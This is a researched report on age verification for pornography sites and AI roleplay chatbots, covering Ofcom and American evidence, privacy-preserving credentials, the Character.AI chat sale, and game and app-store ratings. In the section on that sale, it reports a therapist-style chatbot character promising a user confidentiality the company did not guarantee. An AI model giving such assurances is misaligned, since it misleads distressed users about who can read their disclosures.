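Pornhub's check itself is also in doubt. Of the whole panel's 67 visits to the site, 15% lasted more than two minutes. Those children may have got in, but they may also have been trying to, or looking at the non-pornographic material that Pornhub added to its landing page in February 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had met its duty to keep children from pornography. The regulator was concerned that children might be getting in despite the checks, according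 to Jamaica Observer's *UK watchdog opens probe into Pornhub age checks* (2026).

### How many sites have checks, and where the visitors went

By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services in Britain had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Ten more blocked British visitors, and the other 26 showed pornography to anyone. All the top ten had checks. Ofcom found checks at about 90% of the busier services it examined but at 25% or fewer of the less visited ones. A check typically costs a few pence, but small sites may struggle with the other costs and with the loss of visitors. Small sites matter because about 20,000 pornography services have British users.

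The sites that do check ages mostly follow Ofcom's advice. Ofcom questioned 19 services, and 16 of them offered facial age estimation, photo-ID matching or both. All but two of the services using facial estimation had a challenge age, which the dating apps lacked.

Ofcom also compared traffic at 58 services. Daily visitors fell sharply at the services that introduced checks in July 2025, while traffic at services that never did was broadly stable. But ten of the 17 services without checks grew, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 services with checks has fallen steadily as sites without checks have climbed the rankings.

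Across about 21,000 adult sites, estimated daily visitors fell by roughly a third. This figure is a poor measure of the effect on children. The Age Verification Providers Association's *No UK porn use was not halved by age verification* estimates that minors are about 7% of British pornography users. If they visit as often as adults do, stopping all of them would cut visits by only 7%. The association's members sell age checks and its estimate is rough, but minors would have to be a far larger share of users to explain a fall of a third. Most of the decline must therefore come from adults who visited less or from people whose visits the data missed, such as anyone who connected to a VPN before starting to browse.

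### Search engines and enforcement

Search engines help children find sites without checks. Of the children who visited pornography services, 62% reached one directly from a search engine at least once. One 14-year-old boy searched Google for "video for age verification," apparently hoping to fool a face scan. He then searched for pornography and spent about 25 minutes moving between Google and a series of sites, many of which had checks, before ending on one without them.

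Ofcom ran searches to imitate users who weren't logged in. In May 2026, 33% of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. In June, 54% of Bing's did. Ofcom warns against comparing the two figures because it used different methods. Both companies apply stricter settings when they infer that a user is a child, so some children would see fewer of these results. British law requires search engines to minimize children's exposure to pornography but doesn't require them to check ages. Both companies have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

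Ofcom can also investigate the sites and fine their providers. By July 2026 it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had introduced age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers between £50,000 and £1.35 million each. The site whose provider Ofcom fined in September also introduced checks.

Enforcement therefore seems to work on most of the sites Ofcom pursues, but Ofcom has pursued fewer than one in 200. It gives priority to services that are gaining users because they have no checks, which is sensible when it can't investigate them all. Ofcom concludes that well-designed checks are effective at individual services but not yet across the sector.

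### What American adults did when Pornhub closed

The American research measures more precisely how much viewing moved elsewhere. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 550,000 devices between 2022 and 2024. By then, states had begun to require pornography sites to verify users' ages. Pornhub blocked all users, including adults, in nearly every state with such a law. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest sites, ignored the laws.

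Pornhub closed in different states at different times. The researchers could therefore compare devices in a state where it had just closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the closure to eight weeks after. Time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, so the closure probably caused the gap that opened afterward.

The table shows what happened to the time people had been spending on the 25 most used adult sites. The last column covers only the sites that restricted access, and its figures don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

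| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Of every 100 hours on all 25 sites | Of every 100 hours on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 50 | – |
| It continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 | 59 |
| It moved to sites without restrictions | 0.49 | 10 | 21 |
| It disappeared | 0.49 | 10 | 21 |

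Viewing time fell by only a tenth, partly because half of it was on sites that disregarded the law. Even of the time people had spent on sites that did restrict access, only about a fifth disappeared. Nearly all of the time that moved to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25.

Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure by attributing the time that people still spent on restricted sites to VPNs, because the data don't show whether a device was using one. Some of that time may have come from people reading Pornhub's notice about the closure, or from devices the researchers had assigned to the wrong state, but they think these cases are too few to matter much.

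The panel consists entirely of adults, and Pornhub's closure shut out even those willing to show a driving license. If Pornhub had offered a quick age check instead, fewer adults would probably have used VPNs. An effective age check would shut minors out just as the closure did, so the adults' behavior may be a fair guide to what a determined teenager would try, but not to how many would succeed.

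Brown and colleagues found contradictory indirect evidence about minors. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would also be hard to deter. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households. Some of that viewing may have been by children, in which case the closures deterred children more than adults.

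The panel also differs from the general public. Computers made up 87% of its devices, but about 92% of Pornhub's American visits come from mobile devices. The data exclude private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography.

### Other American studies

Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared total website traffic in five states with age-verification laws to traffic in ten states without them. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, users moved from compliant to noncompliant sites, and total visits to 24 popular adult sites fell. This agrees with the browsing records, although traffic totals can't show what individuals did.

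Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied Google searches in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, comparing each state that had an age-check law with a weighted mix of states that did not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, while searches for its noncompliant rival were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

The percentages don't show that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second, because they have different baselines and measure searches rather than visits. Google also locates people by their internet address, so it misplaces anyone who searches through a VPN. Some of the 51% fall probably reflects people who were still visiting.

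Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, followed the searches for longer. Searches for "VPN" rose about 47% in the week Pornhub closed, then faded over roughly 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose about 30% and stayed about 25% higher. People may have kept using VPNs after the searches faded, since someone who has installed one doesn't need to search again. Ford, who opposes the laws, argues that they may be least effective on motivated teenagers, but the search data don't distinguish teenagers from adults.

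### Why both bodies of evidence can be right

British evidence suggests that age checks deter many children, while American evidence shows that site closures did little to reduce viewing by adults. These findings are compatible because they concern different people and different markets.

In Ofcom's study, the typical child who visited pornography services spent ten minutes a month on them. Many of these children were probably curious, and an age check deters a curious 11-year-old more easily than an adult with an established habit. The one child who clearly had such a habit used only sites without age checks.

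Children in Britain also had fewer large sites to turn to. Nearly all the displaced American viewing went to XVideos and XNXX, which both have image gates in Britain. A British child turned away from Pornhub would meet another check at either site, while an American adult could watch both without one. American compliance may have improved since the study's data ended in December 2024, because the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025.

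The difference between the one-third fall in Britain and the one-tenth fall in the United States may also be smaller than it looks. Brown and colleagues could still count people who used VPNs, but Ofcom's traffic data miss many of them. If Brown and colleagues had not counted VPN users, they would have measured a 40% fall in American viewing time instead of 10%. The true fall in British viewing could therefore be well below a third.

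### What carries over to chatbots

Visitors to a free pornography site can usually switch to another without losing anything. Users of a roleplay chatbot have accounts, sometimes subscriptions, and may have months of history with their characters, so adults who use them should be more willing to take an age check. Subscribers have already given the operator their card details, so a credit-card check would add little trouble. Ofcom expects subscription pornography services to lose less revenue than free ones for similar reasons, though it has little data on this so far.

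The same ties could make minors harder to keep out. A 15-year-old attached to a particular character has a reason to get back into the account where it is saved, perhaps by using a parent's face to pass the age check, instead of settling for another app. Users may therefore be less likely to switch services than they are with pornography sites, and more likely to get around the checks, but nobody has measured this. A VPN alone should be less useful on a chatbot, since the operator can keep treating an account as British or as a minor's wherever the user appears to be. Someone who opens a new account through a VPN could avoid this, but would have to start again without the saved characters.

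Minors who have never used a roleplay chatbot have no such ties. They will go to whatever they find through a search engine, an app store or a friend, much as the boy with the Google searches did.

The position of the check matters too. A chatbot that asks for proof of age only when the scene turns explicit works like an in-video gate. Ofcom recommends a front gate for pornography sites because any other arrangement depends on correctly identifying the pornography beforehand. That is even harder when a chatbot writes each reply on the spot.

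Researchers who study chatbots should measure hours of use as well as the number of visitors. Even without the child Ofcom excluded, a tenth of visitors accounted for 78% of the time spent on pornography services. If chatbot use is similarly uneven, an age check could turn away most curious children but miss the few who talk to a character for hours every day and are the most likely to become dependent on it.

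Britain achieved its results after a legal duty to check ages applied to all ten of the largest pornography sites. Britain does not yet have such a duty for chatbots that produce only text. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, its rivals could keep offering it to them, just as XVideos and XNXX stayed open when Pornhub closed in some American states.

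## What do age checks cost in privacy and lost access for adults?

Adults have to give someone evidence of their age before they can use a gated chatbot. How much privacy they lose depends mainly on who receives that evidence and whether the recipient also learns which service they want to use. Some adults will refuse to provide it, and others have no suitable document.

### Who learns what

Lueks and colleagues compare three designs. In one, the online check, the chatbot service sends the user to a third party, either an age-checking company or an organization that already knows the user's age, such as a bank. The third party checks the user's age and sends back the result. Because this happens while the user is trying to get in, the third party typically learns which service they want to use. Lueks and colleagues think this is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to avoid.

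With a device signal, the user's phone or computer checks their age once, for instance by reading the chip in an identity card or estimating age from a selfie that never leaves the device. It then sends the result to any service that requests it. No outside company needs to see the document or know about the visit. But the service has to rely on what the device sends, and a user who can alter the software could make it send a false age.

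With a reusable credential, a bank, government agency or age-checking company checks the user's age once and issues a digitally signed statement, which the user keeps in a wallet app. The user can later use the wallet to prove to a service that they are over 18. The issuer is not involved in that step, and the service can confirm that the proof is genuine without trusting the phone.

| Design | What the service learns | What the checking company learns | What the state learns |
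|---|---|---|---|
| Online check by a third party | Pass or fail, sometimes a name or birth date | The user's document, face or bank identity, and usually which service they want | Nothing directly, unless a government agency does the check and so learns which service |
| Device signal | The age or age range the device reports | Nothing, if the device does the check itself | Nothing new |
| Credential with full privacy protection | Only that the holder is over 18 | The evidence of age, once, but not where the user shows the credential | If it is the issuer, that the person has a credential, but not where they use it |

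A court or government agency may also be able to demand any records these parties keep. A design that creates no record of the visit therefore protects users better than a company's promise not to share one.

### How to prove "over 18" and nothing else

A credential needs three properties to protect privacy. Selective disclosure lets the user's wallet reveal one fact, such as being over 18, while withholding the name and birth date. Issuer unlinkability prevents the issuer from learning where someone uses the credential. Verifier unlinkability prevents services from recognizing a returning user by the proofs they present.

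If a wallet showed the signed statement itself, a person's age checks could be linked to each other, because the signature is unique and works like a serial number. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that the wallet has a valid signature without revealing it.

A simpler proof, devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose the wallet's secret number is 7. Dividing 2⁷ by 23 leaves a remainder of 13, and the service knows the 13 but not the 7. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the secret on today's computers.

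1. The wallet picks a new random number, say 5, and sends the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23, which is 9.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The wallet multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number: 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. It sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 4. (It can use 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)
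4. The service checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 16, so the wallet passes.

The service sees only the 9 and the 4. With numbers of realistic size, it can't calculate the 7 from them, because the wallet's random number disguises it. A wallet without the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but that answer would work only if the service happened to send that challenge. With large numbers, the chance of this is negligible.

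A digital wallet holding an age credential proves that a recognized issuer signed the holder's birth date and that the date is at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or the signature. The wallet uses new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs from the same wallet look unrelated.

Cryptographers have studied such credentials since the early 2000s, but some recent proposals use a simpler method. The issuer gives each user a batch of single-use tokens, like numbered vouchers marked "over 18." Services can't link two visits if the user uses a new token each time. But the issuer can record who received which numbers, so it could identify a user if a service shared the numbers it received. In 2025 Google proposed skipping the issuer and building the proof from the data in a modern passport or identity card. Lueks and colleagues caution that this method is highly complex and that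 other experts have yet to verify it.

None of this prevents an adult from lending a credential to a child. The proof shows that a wallet has a valid credential, but not who is holding the phone. An adult can hand over an unlocked phone or set up a credential on a child's device, and the child can then use it for a long time. Stronger cryptography does very little to prevent this.

Strong privacy can make it harder to detect adults lending their credentials. If a service can't link proofs of age to each other, it can't tell that one adult's credential has opened 40 accounts. Designers can reduce this problem by having the wallet create a separate pseudonym for each service and reuse it on every visit. The service can then limit each credential to one account, though an adult could still open that account for a minor.

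### The EU's app

The European Union's digital identity framework, which provides for wallets that work across its member states, requires all three privacy properties. The EU has also developed a simpler "mini wallet" for age checks, which five member states were piloting in March 2026.

Lueks and colleagues found that the mini wallet does not guarantee unlinkability, so a user might prove their age without giving a name and still leave records that someone could connect to them. Users therefore have to trust the organizations involved not to match up their records, which is a lot to ask of someone signing up for an erotic chatbot.

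American wallets are also at an early stage. The standard for mobile driving licenses allows zero-knowledge proofs, but few services use them. *Papers, Please*, a study of American age checks described below, also raises the concern that a government able to revoke a digital license could cut the holder off from every site that demands one.

### Which methods do Lueks and colleagues prefer?

Lueks and colleagues rank the methods by how well they balance effectiveness against side effects:

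1. Parental controls on the child's own device. These send no identity data to outside companies and require nothing from other adults, but they work only where a parent sets them up.
2. Age checks on the user's device. The service receives only a signal that the user is above the age limit, and the face or document stays on the device.
3. Credentials in a wallet, with strong privacy guarantees. These are more complex, but they also work on desktop computers and give the service proof that a check took place.

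They advise against online checks by third parties because of the risk of tracking, but they accept age inference by a platform that already has the user's data.

One argument against intrusive age checks is that minors can get around them as well as less intrusive ones, by using a VPN or getting help from an adult. On this view, intrusive checks take more privacy from adults without protecting children much better. The argument is weaker for chatbots because a VPN is less useful there than on pornography sites, so a stricter check may keep out more minors.

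Lueks and colleagues recognize that parental controls are not enough where criminal law forbids giving minors certain content, such as pornography, because the provider never learns whether anyone checked the user's age. They consider credentials the minimum acceptable method in those cases. A sexually explicit chatbot fits that exception better than it fits the general ranking, even in countries where the law does not yet treat its text as pornography.

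Device checks also give more power to Apple and Google, whose software runs most phones. If lawmakers required such checks on every operating system, small open-source projects might struggle to comply.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known failure may have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord, according to Ofcom. Discord disclosed the incident in October 2025. It happened at 5CA, an outside customer-service company that used the photos to review appeals from users who disputed an age decision. The trade association for age-check companies told Ofcom about a breach at a customer-service contractor, apparently the same one, and said the system had not been designed for sensitive data.

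Appeals to OpenAI and Character.AI create a similar risk, because someone has to handle users' documents, and a support desk may protect those documents less well than a specialist would.

Deleting documents quickly limits what a thief can take. One pornography service told Ofcom that its age-check company kept facial images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service had cut the time it kept photographs from seven days to three. Several pornography services said they received only a pass or fail result, so a thief who broke into their systems would find no documents from the check.

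Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* examined what happens to the data during an age check. In August 2025 the researchers visited the one million most popular websites from Texas and Georgia, which required age checks for adult sites, and from New York, which did not. They looked for code from 30 age-checking companies. They found it on more than 1,500 sites each in Texas and Georgia, and on more than 500 in New York, so adults there were meeting checks their state did not require.

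More than 60% of the sites with checks used Yoti. The researchers took apart its software and found that it collected details of the user's browser and device that could probably identify the device later. It also shared information with "fourth parties," companies that locate internet addresses, process cards or validate documents. A user who agreed to a check by Yoti might never have heard of these companies.

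When a user chose to prove their age with a credit card, Yoti revealed to the payment company Stripe which website they were trying to enter. Researchers reported this to Yoti, which told them it had fixed the problem, but they have not confirmed the fix. The researchers also showed that a motivated attacker could defeat some of Yoti's protections against altered images.

None of this shows that Yoti misused anyone's data. But an honest adult would have shared their data with several companies, and a minor who defeated the image protections could still get in.

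### How many adults go through with a check?

Surveys give a misleading picture of what adults will accept. In one British poll cited by Lueks and colleagues, 78% agreed that pornography sites should check ages. In another, only 37% said they would show proof of age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app.

In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon observed what people did instead of asking them. They advertised a study of R-rated romantic films and told American participants that they had to verify their age before watching clips. The researchers had built a fake age-checking company, AgeGuardian, which appeared to upload documents and photographs, but none left the participant's device. They randomly assigned 1,635 people to seven versions of the check, with more than 225 in each.

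| Type of check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Email-based age estimation | 86% |
| Facial age estimation | 51% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for age verification and delete identifying information | 27% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for age verification | 24% |
| Government ID, with no promise | 23% |
| Government ID with a liveness check | 18% |

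About 75% of those asked only for a government ID did not complete the check, and the small differences in completion between the promises could have been due to chance. Almost everyone ticked the box, so lack of interest in the films can't explain the refusals. Some people may not have had an ID nearby, but Cranor, Lin and colleagues report in *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* that the most common reasons for discomfort were distrust of the checking company and worry about data security. One participant did not want a government ID tied to "what I watch online."

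In a 2024 Australian survey, two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age online, but only 38% were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print. In the experiment, however, twice as many people completed the face scan as the ID check. The samples differ, but a face scan is also much quicker than finding a passport, which matters more when people are signing up than when they are answering a questionnaire.

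A chatbot operator would probably lose a smaller share of its adults than the experiment suggests. Participants had never heard of AgeGuardian, and those who refused lost only a few film clips, whereas chatbot users could lose their saved characters. About 84% of participants came through Reddit advertisements, and Reddit users may be unusually wary of age checks. *Carded by the Internet*, by Lin, Lieu and colleagues, reports an earlier pilot on a mock gambling site. It also found that fewer people completed the check when it required government ID, but it had only 99 participants.

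Many British adults complete age checks. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025. The count excludes people who gave up, and one person may account for several checks. Among former users of pornography sites who planned to stay away because they worried about proving their age, 94% had at least one concern about personal data.

Combining a face scan with an ID check could lose more adults than a face scan alone. Suppose 1,000 adults, half of them under 25, try to join a roleplay service that scans faces and asks anyone who appears younger than 25 for ID. At the experiment's rates, 510 complete the scan. If the software judges every age correctly, about 255 pass immediately and the other 255 have to show an ID. If 23% of those do, about 59 more get in, for a total of 314. The real total could be higher, because people who accept a face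 scan may be more willing than average to show an ID. Still, a challenge age that keeps out many 17-year-olds could also turn away many of the young adults the service was built for.

Email-based estimation, which can also meet Ofcom's standard, would lose far fewer adults. But it is convenient partly because users don't see how much the checking company looks up.

### Adults who can't prove their age

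An estimated 11% of American adults have no driving license or similar photo ID, according to figures Lueks and colleagues cite. The share is 60% among people aged 15 to 19. Most of that group are minors, but it includes 18- and 19-year-olds, who are the adults most likely to need an ID because of a challenge age.

Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are also less likely to have a document that the service accepts. EU citizens who live in another EU country may not have a national ID from the country they live in. Some older people struggle with the technology, and some poorer people have no phone or camera that can do the check.

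Services can offer these adults another method, such as a credit card check or uploading a foreign passport, but this may give some adults less privacy than others. A German citizen with a digital ID might reveal only that they are over 18, while a visitor has to upload their whole passport.

### What a check costs the operator

The direct price of a check is low. Ofcom estimated the average cost per check at each of a group of British services. The median was about £0.06, and most were at or below £0.10. Some companies also reported setup costs, typically tens of thousands of pounds for those that built their own systems and gave British figures.

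Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users before it banned open-ended chat for minors. Checking that many users once, at £0.06 each, would cost £1.2 million, far less than the company spent on computing in a month.

Losing customers could cost a service far more than the checks themselves. Suppose 100,000 adult subscribers each pay £10 a month. Checking all of them would cost about £6,000, but if only 1% left because of the check, the service would lose £10,000 every month. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to choose a check that users will tolerate than a cheap one, and the check users will tolerate is not always the one that best keeps minors out.

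### Intimate chats and a verified name

A leak of age-check records from a pornography site could reveal that someone visited it. A roleplay service also stores what its users write, which can include sexual fantasies, complaints about a spouse, and suicidal thoughts they have told nobody else. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) cites a court filing that Character.AI had 12 million monthly users in October and that customers typically spent two hours a day on it.

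If the operator stores a user's passport scan with their chats, anyone who steals the data gets proof of who wrote them. Without the scan, the user might be able to deny writing them. The operator can avoid this danger by recording only that the user is an adult instead of keeping the scan.

But the account may still identify its owner through an email address, a payment card, an IP address or details mentioned in conversation. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof protects only the age check, not the conversations that follow, which usually reveal much more than a date of birth.

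Age inference creates a different problem, because software has to analyze users' behavior and, on a chatbot, often their conversations. Social media companies told Ofcom that they preferred inference partly because document checks would require collecting far more personal data from young users. But on a roleplay service, an operator that uses past conversations to guess ages has a reason to keep them, even though users would be much safer if it deleted old chats or stored them only on the user's device.

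Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says age inference must comply with data protection law. It also considers inference ineffective at present for keeping underage users out of unsuitable services, so adults may be giving up this privacy for little benefit. When the software wrongly flags an adult as underage, the operator may ask for an identity document. The adult then has to link their identity to the account whose contents raised suspicion.

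### The sale of Character.AI's chats

When Character.AI went bankrupt, its users' conversations became one of the assets it could sell. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a release from Oregon's justice department (Duncan, 2026). The buyer would not have had to honor users' requests to delete their data.

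The attorneys general said the records linked each chat to the user's profile and included internet addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), a summary of a release from California's attorney general. So the data could identify people even if Character.AI had never seen their passports.

Many users had reason to think their chats were private. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Smalley reported that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted a similar promise in a filing and called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous." The model, not an employee, produced these promises because a therapist would plausibly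 say them, but a distressed user could easily take them as the company's word.

Character.AI also tried to hide who was behind the opening bid of $10 million. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when the company selected it. A judge approved the bid only on condition that the company name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The court also appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to review the proceedings, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

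The terms announced on December 2 addressed part of the objection. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and it will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that adults can keep using it. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* reports Character.AI's denial that this was a sale to a data buyer. Disney separately won certain legal claims and a license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

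Character.AI can exclude minors only as accurately as it can identify them, and its announcement did not explain how it would identify their accounts. If it relies on the ages users entered, the buyer will receive the chats of a 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old along with those of adults. A mistake in an age check can therefore violate a minor's privacy as well as expose them to adult content.

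Adults received much less protection. Their histories will transfer by default, and the only protection announced for them is the buyer's commitment to maintain Character.AI's privacy standards. If the company had collected and kept users' identity documents itself, the sale could have included them too.

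## What do ratings and playtime limits in video games show?

Rating bodies have sorted video games by age since the 1990s, and China and South Korea have also limited when minors may play. Like roleplay chatbots, many games now run online, change after release and earn more the longer people stay.

### How a game gets its rating

In North America, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry set up, reviews a game's violence, sex and other material and assigns a rating such as M (Mature), for ages 17 and over. Most of Europe uses Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), which rates games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18, but Germany has its own body, the USK. Publishers tell PEGI what their games contain, then staff at a Dutch and a British organization play each game and issue the final rating, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026).

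Online stores have too many games for examiners to play each one before rating it. PEGI used to issue about 1,500 licenses a year and now issues about that many a day. For most downloads, the rating bodies therefore share a questionnaire run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). The developer answers one set of questions, and software turns the answers into a separate rating for each region. Nobody has to play the game first, but a rating body can review it later and change the rating. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both* says that misrepresenting an app can lead to its removal.

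### Voluntary labels and legal bans

Some ratings are only advice. In Australia, M means that a game is recommended for ages 15 and over, but a younger child can legally buy it. Australia's MA 15+ and R 18+ ratings are legal restrictions. PEGI took over legal responsibility for game ratings in Britain in 2012, according to Esports Legal News' *PEGI 2026 Compliance Guide* (2026), and British shops can be prosecuted for selling a game to a child below its rating. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brown* prevents American states from banning the sale of violent games to minors, so it's up to companies to enforce ratings there. Console makers generally refuse unrated games, and many shops refuse to sell M-rated games to children.

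The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer regulator, tested shops by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy M-rated games. In the first survey, in 2000, shops turned away only 16% of them, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. The share who could buy a game fell to 69% in 2003, 42% in 2006 and 20% in 2008, when the survey covered 253 stores. In 2010 and 2012 it was 13%, the lowest for any product the FTC tested.

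So voluntary enforcement can work well. The FTC (2009) told Congress that most of the retailers belonged to an ESRB council that sent undercover shoppers to check on them twice a year. The FTC also published results for individual chains, which must have embarrassed the worst ones. In 2006, 63% of the teenagers could buy a game at regional or local sellers, compared with 35% at national ones.

In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but it sold R-rated DVDs, which have the same age limit, to 51% of those who tried. Its staff could evidently tell when a customer was too young, so the results probably differed because the company took the age limit on games more seriously.

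These surveys measured sales to children who shopped alone, so they missed games that parents bought for them. They also predate the shift from discs to downloads.

### Missing labels in online stores

Leon Xiao, who studies games regulation, has tested whether online stores label loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with a random reward. The rating bodies ESRB and PEGI agreed in 2020 to mark games that sell them. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) compared 66 games that both bodies had rated and at least one had labeled. The two bodies disagreed about 40, mostly because the ESRB did not go back and label older games. Among the 31 games that both had a fair chance to label, they disagreed about only five.

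The questionnaire system did much worse. Xiao picked 100 games on Google Play that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes, and 71 had no label. He played all 71 and found loot boxes still on sale in every one. IARC replied that the label had reached Google Play only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier didn't need it. Xiao then easily found 11 more unlabeled games released after that date, though IARC said many of them had been submitted for rating before then. Nobody had been checking for missing labels, but IARC added them to most of the games within weeks of receiving Xiao's findings.

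Britain's games industry also promised to restrict loot boxes under its own rules, which took effect in July 2024. Xiao's later study, described by the Royal Society (2025), examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. None sought explicit parental consent before letting minors buy loot boxes, and only 23.5% disclosed the loot boxes in their marketing. The industry body had promised severe fines and removal from app stores, but it had taken no action more than six months after researchers reported the offending games.

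Legal requirements can work better than store rules. In China, where the law requires games to publish the odds of winning each item, 95.6% of popular iPhone games with loot boxes did so. In Britain, where only Apple's store rules required it, 64% did. But a law with weak penalties may achieve little. Since September 2024, Australia has required new games to be rated at least M if they contain loot boxes and R 18+ if they contain simulated gambling. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) found that a year later, 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's store and 48% on Google Play had the wrong rating. The maximum penalty was about $6,000, while some of these games earned millions of dollars a day.

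### What a rating leaves out

A traditional rating describes what the developer put into a game. Examiners cannot review what players will say to each other online after release, such as one player describing sex acts to another, so the ESRB warns that it does not rate online interactions. For apps such as YouTube and Facebook, PEGI replaces the age rating with a mark that recommends parental guidance, because these apps have no fixed content to classify beforehand.

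An AI character creates the same difficulty even when no other person is involved, because the model writes its lines during play. The developer can restrict the model, which it cannot do with a stranger in a chatroom, but this does not show that it can keep a chatbot's output within a rating.

PEGI has begun to rate some features as well as content. Since June 2026, these minimum ratings have applied to newly submitted games:

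| Feature | Minimum rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Time-limited offers and paid subscriptions | 12 |
| Players can lose things they already have if they don't return | 12 |
| Paid random items, including loot boxes | 16 |
| Player chat with no blocking, muting, reporting or moderation | 18 |

This is a more useful model for chatbots because an examiner can't read every future conversation, but can see whether an app punishes a child for staying away. PEGI also did not wait for proof of harm. It set the minimum age rating for games with loot boxes at 16 even though academics had told it there was no hard evidence that loot boxes led to gambling.

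But a lower rating seems to be a weak incentive for safer design. Under the new rules, a game with time-limited offers can be rated 7 instead of 12 if spending is off until a parent turns it on, as the law firm Bird & Bird (2026) explains. Germany introduced a similar concession earlier, but only one game used it in two years.

Ratings also depend on parents to enforce them. In a survey of 5,114 parents published by PEGI (2026), 79% recognized its age icons, and half of those parents always followed them when buying games for their children. A quarter of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds did not regulate their children's online interactions at all. An advisory rating would therefore do little to keep many teenagers away from a permissive chatbot.

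### How app stores rate AI characters

Apple and Google control what most phone users can install, so their ratings matter more for roleplay apps than PEGI's ratings of disc and console games do. Apple uses its own rating system, separate from PEGI and IARC. 9to5Mac reported that Apple told developers in 2025 to take chatbots into account when rating their apps.

Since November 16, 2026, Apple has required developers submitting updates to declare whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, according to its *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Any app that includes one gets a minimum rating of 18+, and developers must make the declaration for all apps by January 12, 2027. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* specifies that the rule covers both scripted and generated companions. Apple bans apps with graphic sexual content from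 its store.

The rule does not cover a companion that stays platonic. Apple's categories include violence, gambling and medical advice, but not emotional dependence. An app that encouraged a lonely 13-year-old to talk to it all night could still get a low rating if it avoided romance and other restricted material.

Users create many of the characters on roleplay apps, so a developer may not know everything its app contains. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* describes an Apple rule that requires apps to have a way to restrict creators' content by age if it exceeds the app's rating.

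Valve, which runs the computer games store Steam, is stricter about sex. It sells games with explicit sexual content that its staff can examine before release, but its *Content Survey* bans such content if an AI generates it during play, because Valve considers the legal and customer risks too great. For other material generated during play, developers must explain how they will prevent illegal output.

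Most of these ratings still rely on what developers declare. Deepsee.io, a company that screens advertising, examined 4,346 AI companion apps on Apple's and Google's stores in a study updated in July 2026. PPC Land reports that 60% were rated as available to minors. Google Play rated one of them, Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI, suitable for everyone. Deepsee.io selected apps mainly by their titles and descriptions, so many of the 60% may be harmless. The study also predates Apple's new rule.

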